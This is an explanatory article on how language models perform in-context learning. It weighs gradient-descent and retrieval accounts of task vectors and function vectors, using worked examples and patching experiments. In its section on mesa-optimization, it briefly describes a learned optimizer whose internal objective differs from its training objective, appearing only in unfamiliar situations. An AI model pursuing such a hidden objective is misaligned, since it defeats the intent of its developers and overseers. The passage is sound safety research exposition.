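# Task vectors and function vectors as an explanation of in-context learning in language models

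## In-context learning and two explanations of it

In-context learning is a language model's ability to infer a task from examples or instructions in its prompt and perform it without any change to its weights, the numbers that training adjusts. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann et al., 2020) described this ability at length in GPT-3, an OpenAI model with 175 billion weights. On TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions, GPT-3 answered 64.3% correctly with only an instruction, 68.0% with one worked example in the prompt, and 71.2% with as many examples as would fit, typically between 10 and 100.

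*In-Context Learning Creates Task Vectors* (Hendel, Geva and Globerson, 2023) gives a simple example of in-context learning, the prompt "Apple → Red, Lime → Green, Corn →". A capable model continues with "Yellow", although the word "colour" is not in the prompt. Each solved pair is a demonstration, and the new input, "Corn", is the query. This prompt is two-shot because it has two demonstrations. The zero-shot prompt "Corn →" has none, so it does not specify whether a colour, a plural or a translation should follow.

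Brown and colleagues chose their terms to leave open whether a model learns a task from scratch while it processes the prompt or recognises a pattern from its training. Each possibility has led to an explanation. On the gradient-descent account, successive layers fit a predictor to the demonstrations in steps that reduce its error. On the retrieve-and-apply account, the demonstrations identify a function that the model learned in pretraining, and later layers apply it.

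Much of the evidence concerns a vector inside the model that appears to represent the task. Researchers call it a task vector when they take it directly from the model's hidden state at the end of the prompt, and a function vector when they build it by summing the average outputs of a few selected components. Such a vector fits both explanations. It could activate a function the model already has, which would be retrieval, or it could store the result of gradient descent.

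### The parts of a transformer

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens, which may be whole words or fragments of them. For example, one version of Meta's Llama model splits "Colosseum" into four tokens (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, 2026, *PatchLens*). The transformer turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers, and passes these vectors through a stack of layers. A token's vector after a given layer is its hidden state. Each layer adds its results to the vector it receives, so the hidden states at one token form a running sum, called the residual stream. After the last layer, a final matrix turns the sum at the last token into a score for every token in the vocabulary, and these scores determine the next token.

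Because the final vector is a sum, a researcher can measure how much each component contributed to it and can add a vector from elsewhere.

Each layer has two kinds of component. A feedforward network processes every token on its own. Attention heads copy information from some token positions to others. Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, write the output of one head at position i as

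Σⱼ aᵢⱼ xⱼ W, summed over all positions j up to and including i,

where xⱼ is the hidden state at position j, W is a learned matrix that selects what to copy, and aᵢⱼ is an attention weight that sets how much to copy from position j. The head gets these weights by scoring how well the states at the two positions match. A function called the softmax then makes the scores positive and scales them to add up to one.

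Each position can use information only from itself and earlier positions. In the fruit prompt, the model produces its answer at the last arrow. That position initially contains no information about "Apple" or "Red", and only attention heads can bring that information there. If a vector at that arrow does represent the task, attention heads must have brought in the information used to form it.

Researchers test what such a vector does by patching, which means replacing an internal activation with one recorded in another run, or adding the recorded one to it. Lincroft and colleagues illustrate this with two prompts. A model completes "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris" and "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome". The researcher then reruns the Colosseum prompt but overwrites one hidden state with the corresponding one from the Eiffel Tower run. If the answer changes to "Paris", that hidden state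 was sufficient to produce "Paris" in the new setting. If the answer stays "Rome", the relevant information was elsewhere. A positive result shows only sufficiency, because the model may reach its answer by another route when nobody intervenes.

### Fitting a predictor inside the forward pass

Gradient descent, the procedure that trains neural networks, measures how the error changes as each weight changes, then moves every weight a small step in the direction that lowers the error. A forward pass, the single run from prompt to output, changes no weights. But *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent* (von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues, 2023) showed that one attention layer can exactly reproduce the effect of a gradient step computed from the examples in the prompt.

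Their setting is linear regression. There are N demonstrations, each a pair of an input xᵢ and an output yᵢ, and the predictor is a matrix W that turns an input x into the prediction Wx. The error to reduce is the average squared miss:

L(W) = (1/2N) Σᵢ ‖W xᵢ − yᵢ‖²

One gradient step with learning rate η changes W by

ΔW = −(η/N) Σᵢ (W xᵢ − yᵢ) xᵢᵀ

What the model needs is only the effect of that change on the query x′, which is

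ΔW x′ = (η/N) Σᵢ (yᵢ − W xᵢ) (xᵢ · x′)

The last line has the form of an attention head. For each demonstration there is a score, xᵢ · x′, which measures how well its input matches the query. Multiplying it is the part of that demonstration's output which the predictor still gets wrong, and the head sums these products over all the demonstrations. Von Oswald and colleagues had to drop the softmax, which leaves a simplified form known as linear attention, and they assumed that each demonstration occupies one token holding input and output side by side. With those two changes they could write down weights for a single head that make the match exact. (Their construction accumulates the negative of the prediction, and a final multiplication by −1 restores the sign.)

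A small example shows the equivalence at work. Take the demonstrations 1 → 2 and 2 → 4 and the query 3. The predictor is y = w × x, the weight w starts at 0, and the step size, which is η/N in the formula, is 0.1. At w = 0 the predictor misses the two outputs by 2 and 4, so the first gradient step moves the weight to 0.1 × (2×1 + 4×2) = 1. The prediction for 3 is then 3. Linear attention gets there without computing the weight:

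0.1 × (2×1×3 + 4×2×3) = 3

Each product contains a demonstration's output, its input and the query. The sum is the same; only the order of multiplication differs.

Each further gradient step requires the errors left by the previous one. The layer updates the demonstrations as well as the query, replacing each demonstration's output with its remaining error. After the first layer, the outputs 2 and 4 become 1 and 2. The next layer applies the same formula to these errors, so K stacked layers perform K gradient steps.

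| Layer | Outputs still to fit | Added to the prediction | Prediction for 3 | Equivalent weight w |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 and 4 | 3 | 3 | 1 |
| 2 | 1 and 2 | 1.5 | 4.5 | 1.5 |
| 3 | 0.5 and 1 | 0.75 | 5.25 | 1.75 |

The weight approaches 2 and the prediction approaches 6, with each layer halving the remaining distance. After ten layers the prediction would be 5.994. The weight is only implicit, as the number that 3 must be multiplied by to get the current prediction, and no layer stores it separately.

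The step size, by contrast, is a fixed property of the layer, and training has to find a good one. With a step of 0.2 instead of 0.1, a single layer would reach 6. With inputs ten times larger, the pairs 10 → 20 and 20 → 40, a step of 0.1 would move the weight from 0 to 100. Von Oswald and colleagues found this kind of fragility in practice. Their trained layer lost accuracy on inputs outside its training range, closely matching the drop for real gradient descent.

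That comparison matters more than the construction, which shows only that suitable weights exist. They trained single linear-attention layers on newly generated regression problems, mostly with ten demonstrations and ten-dimensional inputs. On 10,000 new problems, the trained layer and one step of gradient descent with a tuned learning rate gave almost identical predictions. Because different algorithms can make the same predictions, they also inspected the weights. After a correction for scale, the trained weights matched the ones they had written by hand. Models with several layers did better than the same number of plain gradient steps, and their behaviour matched a variant of gradient descent that converges faster because it also transforms the inputs at every step.

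Ahn, Cheng and colleagues (2023) proved part of this in *Transformers learn to implement preconditioned gradient descent for in-context learning*. For a single linear-attention layer trained on regression problems drawn at random from Gaussian distributions, the weights with the lowest possible training error carry out one step of preconditioned gradient descent, in which the step size in each direction depends on how widely the inputs spread in that direction. Their theorems for deeper models are weaker, covering only restricted sets of weights or points where the gradient of the training error is zero, which training may not reach.

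One difference between this construction and real language models is that it lacks softmax. Dragutinović, Saxe and Singh (2025), in *Softmax > Linear*, partly closed this gap by extending the construction to classification and to ordinary softmax attention. Their layer performs a gradient step in which demonstrations farther from the query have less influence, and the step is smaller when many demonstrations are close to it. They confirmed the pattern in trained models, but these had a single layer and the task was synthetic, classifying points on a sphere.

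Another gap is that the construction needs each input and its output in a single token, while "Apple" and "Red" are separate tokens in the fruit prompt. When von Oswald and colleagues gave a two-layer model inputs and outputs as separate tokens, it reached the accuracy of one gradient step, not two, and they found signs that the first layer was used to merge each pair. A further objection is that all these models were trained only on regression or classification problems laid out as demonstrations and a query, so in-context learning was the only thing they could learn. In *Uncovering mesa-optimization algorithms in Transformers*, von Oswald, Schlegel and colleagues (2023) addressed this by training transformers on plain next-token prediction, as language models are, and still found a gradient-based procedure spread over several layers. However, the training sequences came from simulated dynamical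 systems, not text.

A linear fit to "Apple → Red" and "Lime → Green" cannot yield "Yellow" for "Corn" unless the model already represents corn in a way that makes its colour available. The gradient-descent account can accommodate this, because von Oswald and colleagues showed that a feedforward network can first transform the inputs and attention can then fit a linear predictor to the result. Early layers would turn each word into a vector with colour among its components, and later layers would fit weights that pick out that component. On this reading, the knowledge that corn is yellow still comes from pretraining and the gradient steps only select colour, so the two accounts are closer on the fruit prompt than on the arithmetic one. Von Oswald and colleagues expected their results on linear attention to explain "a limited part of a complex process".

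### Retrieving a function and applying it

Under the retrieve-and-apply account, a model given the prompt "1 → 2, 2 → 4, 3 →" already has some way of computing doubling, because its training text contained many examples of it. The demonstrations identify doubling as the task, and later layers apply it to 3 and produce 6, so no weight has to move from 0 towards 2. Two demonstrations are enough because selecting a function the model already has takes far less information than building one.

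Hendel and colleagues put the idea as an equation. Write S for the demonstrations, x for the query and T for the whole transformer. Their proposal is that

T([S, x]) = f(x; θ), where θ = A(S).

The procedure A turns the demonstrations into a vector θ without using the query. The rule f then turns the query into the answer using θ but not the demonstrations. In the fruit prompt, θ would stand for something like "the colour of", and f would apply it to "Corn". *In-Context Learning Creates Task Vectors* suggested that the early layers compute θ at the last arrow and the remaining layers apply it. The paper tested this by patching the hidden state at that arrow into a prompt without demonstrations, which was the first extraction of a task vector under that name. It acknowledges borrowing the name from model editing, where a "task vector" is a direction in the space of weights.

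Both halves of the split are substantive claims, because a transformer could instead mix the demonstrations and the query throughout its computation. At the arrow token, attention gives every layer after the first access to both. For instance, the model could find the demonstration most similar to the query and copy its output, without ever forming a summary of the task that is separate from the query.

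The equation can hold whether or not θ came from retrieval. Hendel and colleagues introduce it with a linear predictor, where θ is a set of fitted coefficients, and they call A a "learning algorithm". In the doubling example, the weight of 1.75 after three gradient steps could serve as θ. The two accounts differ on whether A produces its vector by selecting a function the model already has or by fitting a new one. Hendel and colleagues state that they do not explain how the vector forms or how the later layers use it.

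Later theory makes the overlap more concrete. *Understanding Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* (2025) conjectures that a task vector is a linear combination of the demonstrations. The weight from a single gradient step starting at zero is also a linear combination of them, since 0.1 × (2×1 + 4×2) is a weighted sum over the two pairs. *Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* (2025), which studies how task vectors form in trained transformers, counts one as formed when a zero-shot prompt with the vector inserted does nearly as well as the full prompt and better than the zero-shot prompt alone. This criterion doesn't depend on how the vector was produced, so a fitted predictor could also satisfy it.

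### The Bayesian version

Xie, Liang and colleagues (2021), in *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference*, gave the retrieval idea a probabilistic form. *The Mystery of In-Context Learning* (2023), a survey of the field, credits them as the first to read in-context learning this way. In their picture every document in the training data has a hidden theme, which they call a concept, and a model that predicts text well must work out the concept from the words so far. A biography, for example, tends to run from a name to a nationality to an occupation. Given the prompt "Albert Einstein was German, Mahatma Gandhi was Indian, Marie Curie was", the model infers the concept that the examples share and continues with "Polish". The formula is

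p(output | prompt) = ∫ p(output | concept, prompt) p(concept | prompt) d(concept)

The model's answer is an average of every concept's prediction, weighted by how probable the concept is given the prompt. As demonstrations accumulate, nearly all the weight shifts to one concept, and the average approaches that concept's prediction.

The doubling prompt is an example of this shift. Suppose the model has three candidate tasks from pretraining, "add one", "double" and "square", with starting probabilities of 50%, 30% and 20%, and that each task gives its own correct output 90% of the time and any particular other output 1% of the time. The demonstration 1 → 2 fits both "add one" and "double", so "add one" still leads "double", 62% to 37%. The demonstration 2 → 4 fits "double" and "square" but not "add one". Only "double" fits both demonstrations, so its probability rises to 97%. For the query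 3, the three tasks would give 4, 6 and 9, and the model answers 6.

Xie and colleagues proved a general version of this. Prompts look odd as text because a biography does not normally jump from "German" to "Mahatma Gandhi". They showed that the correct concept still becomes the most probable as demonstrations accumulate, provided that each demonstration distinguishes it from the alternatives by more than the error the unnatural format introduces. They also generated a small artificial dataset with this hidden concept structure. Transformers trained on it learned in context, and their accuracy rose with the number and length of the examples. Removing the concept structure from the data made in-context learning worse. LSTMs, an older kind of recurrent network, also learned in context on the same data, which suggests that the effect does not depend on attention, the component the gradient construction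 relies on.

The theorem assumes that the prompt's concept belongs to the family present in pretraining, so it covers the recognition of known tasks and offers no guarantee for new ones. Whether Bayesian inference amounts to retrieval depends on how broad that family is. With three candidate tasks, inference means picking one from a list. If the family contains every line y = w × x, inferring the task means estimating w from the demonstrations, which is regression again. The Bayesian account specifies what the model should output given its pretraining and the prompt, but not which computation in the layers produces that output.

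Researchers dispute whether language models are Bayesian even in this loose sense. *AutoElicit* (2024), a paper on using language models in place of human experts to set statistical assumptions, describes work from 2024 which found that the models violate the martingale property. When the order of the data carries no information, an exact Bayesian learner satisfies this property, meaning that its forecasts do not drift on average as it conditions on samples from its own predictions. A violation is evidence against exact Bayesian inference, but a model could fail this test and still use demonstrations to pick out a known task.

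### Why the difference matters

Training searches for weights that give low error, and in principle it can find a network that runs a search of its own. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) named this mesa-optimization, with "mesa" as the opposite of "meta". The paper calls the training procedure the base optimizer, and it calls a trained network a mesa-optimizer if the network searches internally for options that score high on an objective represented inside it. Behaviour alone cannot show whether a system searches in this way. A bottle cap keeps water in the bottle, but its designer did the searching for a good shape. The paper raised two safety concerns, that a network may optimize when nobody intended it to, and that its internal objective may differ from the training objective in ways that show up only in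 unfamiliar situations. A language model that ran gradient descent on its demonstrations would be a modest learned optimizer, searching for a predictor with low error on the prompt. Von Oswald and colleagues use "mesa-optimizer" in this sense for both the regression models and the sequence predictors. In both cases the fitted predictor is held in the activations and disappears when the prompt ends. A model that identified doubling and applied it would give no such evidence of search. Even the gradient case fits the definition imperfectly, because the layers in the construction compute the slope of the error but never the error itself, so it is debatable whether they represent an objective. It also differs from the danger that most concerned Hubinger and colleagues, optimization towards goals that extend to the real world.

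## What each explanation predicts

Each account makes several claims, and one experiment may test only some of them. Five claims need separating:

- Compression: at some layer, a single vector holds everything the model will use from the demonstrations.
- Query independence: the vector would be the same for any query.
- Dispensable demonstrations: from that layer on, the model can answer from the vector and the query alone.
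- Fixed repertoire: pretraining determines which functions the model can apply, and the demonstrations only select among them.
- Error correction: the model fits a function to the demonstrations in steps, each working on the error that the previous step left.

The claims about compression, query independence and dispensable demonstrations concern where the model keeps information about the task. Some can be true while others are false. For instance, a model could form a clean summary at the last arrow and still attend to the demonstrations in later layers.

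The model's weights don't change during in-context learning, so pretraining always determines which functions a prompt can elicit. The claim that the repertoire is fixed is therefore trivially true unless "repertoire" means a list of separately learned functions, rather than a whole family such as every line y = w × x.

### Two imaginary models

Suppose two models read the prompt "1 → 2, 2 → 4, 3 →".

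The fitting model takes ten gradient steps like those in the earlier worked example, but it stores the weight explicitly. After the tenth step, its hidden state at the last arrow holds w = 1.998. The remaining layers multiply the query by this number and get 5.994.

The list model stores the three functions from the Bayesian example, "add one", "double" and "square", each with its own code. Its early layers check every function against the demonstrations and write the code for "double" at the last arrow. The remaining layers look up that code, run the function on the query and get 6.

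If a researcher records the hidden state at the last arrow, using a different query such as 7, and patches it into the zero-shot prompt "5 →", the fitting model returns 9.99 and the list model returns 10. Both models also double the query when the researcher patches the same vector into a prompt that demonstrates "add one". In both, the vector compresses the demonstrations, does not depend on the query, and makes the demonstrations unnecessary once it is patched in. They differ in that the list model has a fixed set of tasks, while the fitting model corrects errors. Finding a vector that works therefore does not show which explanation is right.

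Akyürek, Schuurmans and colleagues (2022), in *What learning algorithm is in-context learning?*, proved that a transformer can work like the fitting model. It can compute an updated weight vector from a demonstration, copy it to the query's position and multiply it by the query there. They also trained transformers on regression problems and looked for the intermediate quantities with probes, small networks trained to read a given quantity from the hidden states. One target was the sum of each input times its output, which is 1×2 + 2×4 = 10 in the doubling prompt. The probes could recover this sum at around layer 7 and the fitted weights at around layer 12, as expected if the model builds the weights from the sum. However, probes show only that information is present, not that later layers use it. The order also fits a model that solves the regression directly by a formula, without gradient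 steps, and the predictions of their deeper models were closest to this exact solution.

Some gradient-descent models would fail the patching test. In the construction by von Oswald and colleagues, no layer stores the weight. After three layers, the last token holds 5.25, the running prediction for the query 3. If that state were patched into "5 →", which has no demonstrations to fit, the output would still be 5.25. A successful patch is therefore evidence against this construction as a full explanation.

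But according to *Understanding Task Vectors in In-Context Learning*, linear-attention transformers that solve regression by gradient descent do form task vectors when the prompt has an arrow token between each input and its output. After patching, such a vector acts as a single new demonstration. For the doubling prompt, it might be the sum of the two pairs, 3 → 6. The later layers could then continue the optimization by fitting a weight to that pair. With a step size of 0.1, the answer for the query 5 would be 9 after one step and 9.9 after two.

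The retrieve-and-apply account implies a fixed repertoire. It also requires a signal that identifies the function, but several tokens could share that signal, so the account does not imply compression. Hendel and colleagues' equation adds compression, query independence and dispensable demonstrations, but does not specify whether the repertoire is fixed. The gradient-descent account implies error correction and leaves the other four claims open.

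Both accounts could also be right about different parts of the computation, if a model used gradient steps to find the vector that calls up a stored function. Researchers already do something similar outside the forward pass when they use ordinary gradient descent to fit soft prompts, which are vectors that steer a model with frozen weights. Hendel and colleagues compare task vectors to soft prompts, but note that the model computes a task vector during the forward pass.

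### How the authors framed their results

Hendel and colleagues frame their work in terms of statistical learning theory, where a learner searches a family of functions, each with its own parameter vector θ, for one that fits its examples. They note that studies of gradient descent in transformers assume a known parameter space, such as the coefficients in a regression, while their own work focuses on "identifying such a parameter space for LLMs". In this framing, a task vector could be what gradient descent adjusts. They limit their claim to simple tasks where one vector is enough, and say that more complex cases may need a richer set of parameters.

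Todd, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, use wording closer to retrieval. They compare a function vector to a function reference in programming, a value that a program can pass around and later use to call a function. They write that the vector "triggers the execution of a specific procedure" rather than performing the task itself. They say this partly because adding the vector works well in the early-middle layers and much less well in late ones, which suggests to them that it sets off nonlinear computation in later layers. The fitting model would show the same drop, since its stored weight is useless unless a later layer multiplies it by the query.

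Todd and colleagues call function vectors "not yet a complete accounting of how ICL [in-context learning] works." They list the gradient-descent and Bayesian accounts among earlier work and describe their contribution as a study of mechanisms inside the model. Neither they nor the group behind the task-vector paper claims to have refuted the gradient-descent account.

### Observations that would separate the accounts

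Shen, Mishra and Khashabi (2023), in *Do pretrained Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent?*, distinguish two claims about in-context learning as gradient descent. The first is that some transformer weights carry out gradient descent on the demonstrations. The second, which observations on language models can test, is that pretraining on text produces such weights.

The most direct test uses a function absent from pretraining. If both imaginary models get the prompt "1 → 3, 2 → 6, 4 →", the fitting model moves its weight to almost 3 and answers about 12. The list model doesn't have "triple", so it picks "double", the closest fit on its list, and answers 8.

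A subtler list model would blend its functions. Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023), in *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*, use such an estimator as a benchmark. It stores the weights w₁, w₂, … of the pretraining tasks and predicts with their average,

w = Σₖ pₖ wₖ, where pₖ is proportional to exp(−Eₖ / 2σ²).

Here Eₖ is the total squared error of stored weight wₖ on the demonstrations, and σ² is the variance of the noise in the outputs, which Raventós and colleagues set to 0.25. Suppose the stored weights are 1, 2 and 4. On the tripling demonstrations their errors are 20, 5 and 5, so 2 and 4 get equal shares, 1 gets almost nothing, and the average is 3. The list model therefore triples even though "triple" is not on its list. With the demonstrations 1 → 10 and 2 → 20, however, the average is only 4, because it cannot leave the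 range of the stored weights. Ridge regression, a standard line-fitting method that pulls the weight slightly towards zero, gives 9.5. A fair test therefore needs functions that no weighted average of familiar ones can match. Raventós and colleagues found both behaviours in small transformers, depending on how many tasks the transformers had been trained on.

This estimator computes errors on the demonstrations, but only to score stored functions. It never adjusts a function to reduce those errors. Finding that a model computes errors would therefore not be enough to show that it uses gradient descent.

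In language tasks, it is hard to be sure that a function is new to the model. Pan, Gao and colleagues (2023), in *What In-Context Learning "Learns" In-Context*, separate task recognition, which needs only the inputs and the labels, from task learning, which also needs their pairing. They test for learning by replacing labels such as "positive" and "negative" with arbitrary numbers or letters. But a model could pass by recognising sentiment and then renaming its outputs, and Pan and colleagues concede that such mechanisms might count as "an advanced form of 'task recognition'". Their distinction also differs from the one between retrieval and optimization, because retrieval can depend on the pairing too. The prompts "1 → 2, 2 → 1" and "1 → 1, 2 → 2" have the same inputs and outputs, so a list model that stored both "swap" and "copy" would need the pairing to choose between them.

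The order of the demonstrations is not a decisive test, because strong order effects count against exact versions of both accounts. Full-batch gradient descent ignores order, since it adds up the errors on all demonstrations before each step. With the inconsistent pairs 1 → 2 and 2 → 6, a starting weight of 0 and a step of 0.1, it moves the weight to 1.4 in either order. If the model updates after each demonstration, as in the construction by Akyürek and colleagues, the weight ends at 1.32 in the order given and 1.28 in reverse. Shen and colleagues argue that in-context learning in real models cannot be full-batch gradient descent because it depends on order, and they found it more order-sensitive than one-at-a-time updates too. The list model also ignores order, since it sums errors over the demonstrations.

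How much each demonstration contributes is more informative. In the first gradient step from zero, before scaling by the step size, the pair 1 → 2 contributes 2 and the pair 2 → 4 contributes 8, regardless of the other demonstrations. In later steps, each contribution depends on the remaining error, which depends on the other demonstrations. *How Few-Shot Examples Add Up* (2026) reports that a function vector is approximately a weighted sum of vectors from the individual demonstrations, with weights that do not depend on the prompt. This would fit a single gradient step better than several, and it would also fit a list model, which scores each function by summing over demonstrations.

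The two kinds of model should also improve at different rates as the prompt gets longer. When a model only has to identify a task, each demonstration adds evidence and the chance of error shrinks exponentially. *Out of Support, Not Out of Reach* (2026) calculates this error exactly for one setting of how informative each demonstration is, and finds that it falls from 0.503 with one demonstration to about 1 in 100 million with 64. An estimate of a weight from noisy demonstrations improves far more slowly, with its squared error roughly halving each time the number of demonstrations doubles. Without noise the contrast disappears, because a few demonstrations determine the weight exactly.

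Both imaginary models stop needing the demonstrations at some depth, so finding such a depth does not distinguish them, but patching in a vector taken before that depth would. Vectors taken from the fitting model after one, two and three steps and patched into "5 →" give 5, 7.5 and 8.75, approaching 10. A vector taken from the list model before it has ruled out "add one" might give 6, the correct answer to a different task. In the construction by von Oswald and colleagues, the query's prediction draws on the demonstrations in every layer, so blocking access to them at any depth should reduce accuracy.

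Finally, the explanations predict different limits on the functions one vector can carry. If the vector is a code that calls up a stored function, that function can be of any complexity. If the vector holds a fitted function, the function has to fit in the vector's entries, and a general linear map between vectors of length d has d² coefficients, far more than the d entries of a hidden state. *Understanding Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* proposes that a patched vector acts as one demonstration, in which case it could express only rank-one maps, whose outputs all lie along a single direction. Failures on tasks that need maps of higher rank would be hard to explain if the vector were simply a code.

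In the table, retrieve-and-apply means choosing from a list of separately learned functions.

| Observation | Gradient-descent account | Retrieve-and-apply account |
|---|---|---|
| Patched vector works without demonstrations | Yes, if the model stores a weight or a combined demonstration; no, if it stores only a prediction | Yes, if one vector holds the code |
| Function absent from pretraining | Learns it, if its internal features allow a good fit | Uses the nearest stored function or a blend |
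| Order of demonstrations | No effect with full-batch steps; some effect with one-at-a-time updates | No effect if it weighs all demonstrations equally |
| Contribution of each demonstration | Depends on the others after the first step | Adds a fixed amount to each function's score |
| Error as noisy demonstrations are added | Falls gradually | Falls exponentially |
| Vector taken from an earlier layer | Gives a partial fit | Gives an undecided or wrong choice of task |
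| Functions one vector can carry | Only those whose fitted coefficients fit into it | Any stored function |

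## Moving a hidden state into a prompt without examples

The experiment that introduced task vectors tests together whether a model compresses the demonstrations into a vector, whether that vector is independent of the query, and whether the model can then answer without the demonstrations. In an ordinary forward pass, the last arrow token has access to both the query and the demonstrations in nearly every layer, so Hendel and colleagues had to keep the real query out of A and the demonstrations out of f to test their equation T([S, x]) = f(x; A(S)).

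### The procedure

To keep the real query out of the vector, they used a dummy query. With the fruit prompt, the steps for finding the colour of corn are:

1. Run the model on "Apple → Red, Lime → Green, Plum →", where "Plum" is the dummy query.
2. Record the hidden state at the last arrow after layer L. This is the task vector θ.
3. Run the model on "Corn →", with no demonstrations.
4. After layer L, replace the hidden state at the arrow with θ and let the remaining layers finish.

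If the model answers "Yellow", θ carried the task, and if it answers "Purple", θ carried the answer to the dummy query. The patch overwrites everything the first L layers computed at the arrow, including any information about corn. The remaining layers therefore have to move information from the "Corn" token to the arrow again and combine it with θ.

Because θ is computed with a dummy query, it cannot contain the answer to the real query, although it may still contain traces of "Plum". Hendel and colleagues also tried blocking attention to the query when computing θ, but this performed poorly. The third step removes the demonstrations, so the later layers cannot attend to them.

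They chose L by testing different layers on a separate development set and keeping the one with the highest accuracy. Their models have between 28 and 60 layers, yet accuracy peaked at a similar intermediate layer in all of them. A peak in the middle fits the proposed split, because at an early layer the model has not yet identified the task, and at a late one the hidden state at the arrow already holds the answer for "Plum", with few layers left to process "Corn".

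Late layers can use a suitable task vector, so the decline there comes from what the model's own hidden state contains at that depth. *Task Vectors, Learned Not Extracted* (Yang, Cho and colleagues, 2025) tested this by adding a vector to a hidden state of a zero-shot prompt and adjusting the vector by gradient descent until the model gave the right answers. In Llama 3.1 8B, these trained vectors were more accurate than extracted ones at every layer, and they still had some effect in late layers, where extracted vectors fail. The trained vectors show only what one vector can do, because they were fitted to correct answers outside the forward pass.

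### Accuracy without demonstrations

Hendel and colleagues tested 18 tasks in four categories:

- Algorithmic: the first or last item of a list, the next or previous letter, and conversion to upper or lower case.
- Translation: single words from French or Spanish to English and back.
- Linguistic: plurals, antonyms, and the past tense or gerund of a verb.
- Knowledge: a country's capital, a person's native language, a place's continent, and the religion associated with a person or place.

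The models were LLaMA with 7, 13 and 30 billion weights, GPT-J with 6 billion, and Pythia with 2.8, 6.9 and 12 billion. On average, patching kept about 80–90% of the accuracy of the ordinary few-shot prompt. Without demonstrations or a patch, accuracy was 10–20%.

The results behind these averages show large differences between tasks. The first row below averages the per-task results for LLaMA 7B, and each of the other rows is a single task.

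| Model and task | No demonstrations | Patched vector | Few-shot prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 7B, all 18 tasks | 13% | 76% | 84% |
| LLaMA 7B, first item of a list | 87% | 98% | 100% |
| LLaMA 13B, country to capital | 17% | 84% | 86% |
| GPT-J 6B, next letter | 16% | 100% | 86% |
| GPT-J 6B, to lower case | 0% | 46% | 100% |
| Pythia 2.8B, English to Spanish | 10% | 26% | 76% |

LLaMA 7B hardly needs demonstrations to return the first item of a list, so a high score on that task is weak evidence that the vector works. For capitals, the vector replaces the demonstrations almost completely. In Pythia 2.8B, it recovers only a quarter of the gain from demonstrations on English–Spanish translation. GPT-J did better on "next letter" with the vector than with the full prompt, so the patched run is not simply a less accurate version of the ordinary run.

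The result counts against any explanation in which the model must consult the demonstrations while it processes the query, including the construction by von Oswald and colleagues. As with the two imaginary models, we cannot tell from this result whether the model fitted a function to the demonstrations or selected one it had already learned. Selection is more likely for these tasks, because capitals, plurals and common translations all appear in ordinary text, so the models had very probably learned these functions in pretraining.

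Every answer was also a single token, whereas translating a sentence, for example, requires a series of predictions, each dependent on the words before it. Hendel and colleagues list the single-token answers among their limitations, and name arithmetic reasoning as a kind of problem they did not test.

### Clusters, conflicting tasks and readable words

If θ represents the task, it should stay nearly the same when the demonstrations and the dummy query change. Hendel and colleagues computed 50 vectors for each task in LLaMA 7B, using different demonstrations and dummy queries, and plotted them in two dimensions with t-SNE, a method designed to keep neighbouring points close together. Each task formed its own cluster, and tasks from the same category were near each other. t-SNE can distort distances, but in the original space too, vectors for one task were closer to each other than to those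 for other tasks.

Some of this clustering could come from subject matter, because prompts about capitals contain many country names and prompts about letters don't. Subject matter cannot explain why "present to past" and "present to gerund" form separate clusters, since their inputs are the same verbs. But their outputs differ, so the vectors could partly reflect the form of the answers in the prompt. Vectors that are close together also may not work equally well.

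Patching θ into a prompt without demonstrations doesn't show whether the later layers would still use it if demonstrations were available. Hendel and colleagues therefore gave the model demonstrations of one task, A, and patched in the vector of another, B, where both tasks accept the same inputs.

| Task A, demonstrated in the prompt | Task B, patched in | Accuracy on A without the patch | Accuracy on B with the patch |
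|---|---|---|---|
| Next letter | To upper case | 92% | 77% |
| Last item of a list | First item of a list | 95% | 78% |
| Present to past tense | Present to gerund | 96% | 95% |

The model mostly followed the vector rather than the demonstrations. The comparison in the table is generous, however, because it sets accuracy on B against accuracy on A. With an ordinary few-shot prompt, all seven models converted letters to upper case with 100% accuracy and returned the first item of a list at least 96% of the time. The conflict therefore lowered accuracy on those two tasks by about 20 points. Hendel and colleagues suggest that the demonstrations may be partly responsible, but they do not report how many of the wrong answers were correct for task A. The patch changed only the hidden state at the arrow. The hidden state at the query token was still computed with task A's demonstrations in the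 prompt, so it may have contributed to the errors.

They then applied the model's final matrix to θ, as if it were the output of the last layer, and listed the highest-scoring tokens. In LLaMA 13B, the top 20 tokens for the French-to-English vector included "English", "equivalent" and "translate". Those for the previous-letter vector included "alphabet" and "preceding", and those for the capital-cities vector included "capital" and "cities". None of these words were in the prompts. Most of the other tokens, such as "Mason" and "immer" for French to English, had no obvious connection to the task.

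Other models gave different kinds of words. GPT-J's vector for the gerund produced "getting", "storing" and "working", which are typical outputs of the task rather than descriptions of it. Pythia 12B's vector for French to English produced mostly common words and single letters, but patching it in gave 68% accuracy, compared with 80% for the full prompt. So a vector can work without being readable in this way. Readability also depends on the layer. In Llama 2 13B, *Weight Patching* (2026) found mostly unrelated fragments at layers 10 and 15 for a task called "No Comma". At layer 20, halfway through the model, the top tokens included "without", "no" and "zero", and by layer 25 they were mainly punctuation.

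### The depth at which examples stop mattering

Patching creates an input that does not occur in normal use, such as "Corn →" with a hidden state from another prompt. Another way to test whether the model stops needing the demonstrations is to leave every hidden state in place and block access to the demonstrations partway through the model. Sia, Mueller and Duh (2024) did this in *Where does In-context Learning Happen in Large Language Models?* by adding minus infinity to the attention scores for the demonstrations, which the softmax turns into weights of zero. They blocked attention from a chosen layer to the end of the model, measured performance, and repeated the test for every possible starting layer.

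Their tasks had long outputs, unlike the single tokens in the patching experiments. One was translating sentences between English and French, scored by BLEU, which measures overlap with a reference translation. The other was writing short Python programs, scored by whether the program worked. Each prompt had five examples. In the translation prompts, they labelled inputs "Q:" and outputs "A:", because the stronger models could translate without examples when given the labels "English:" and "French:".

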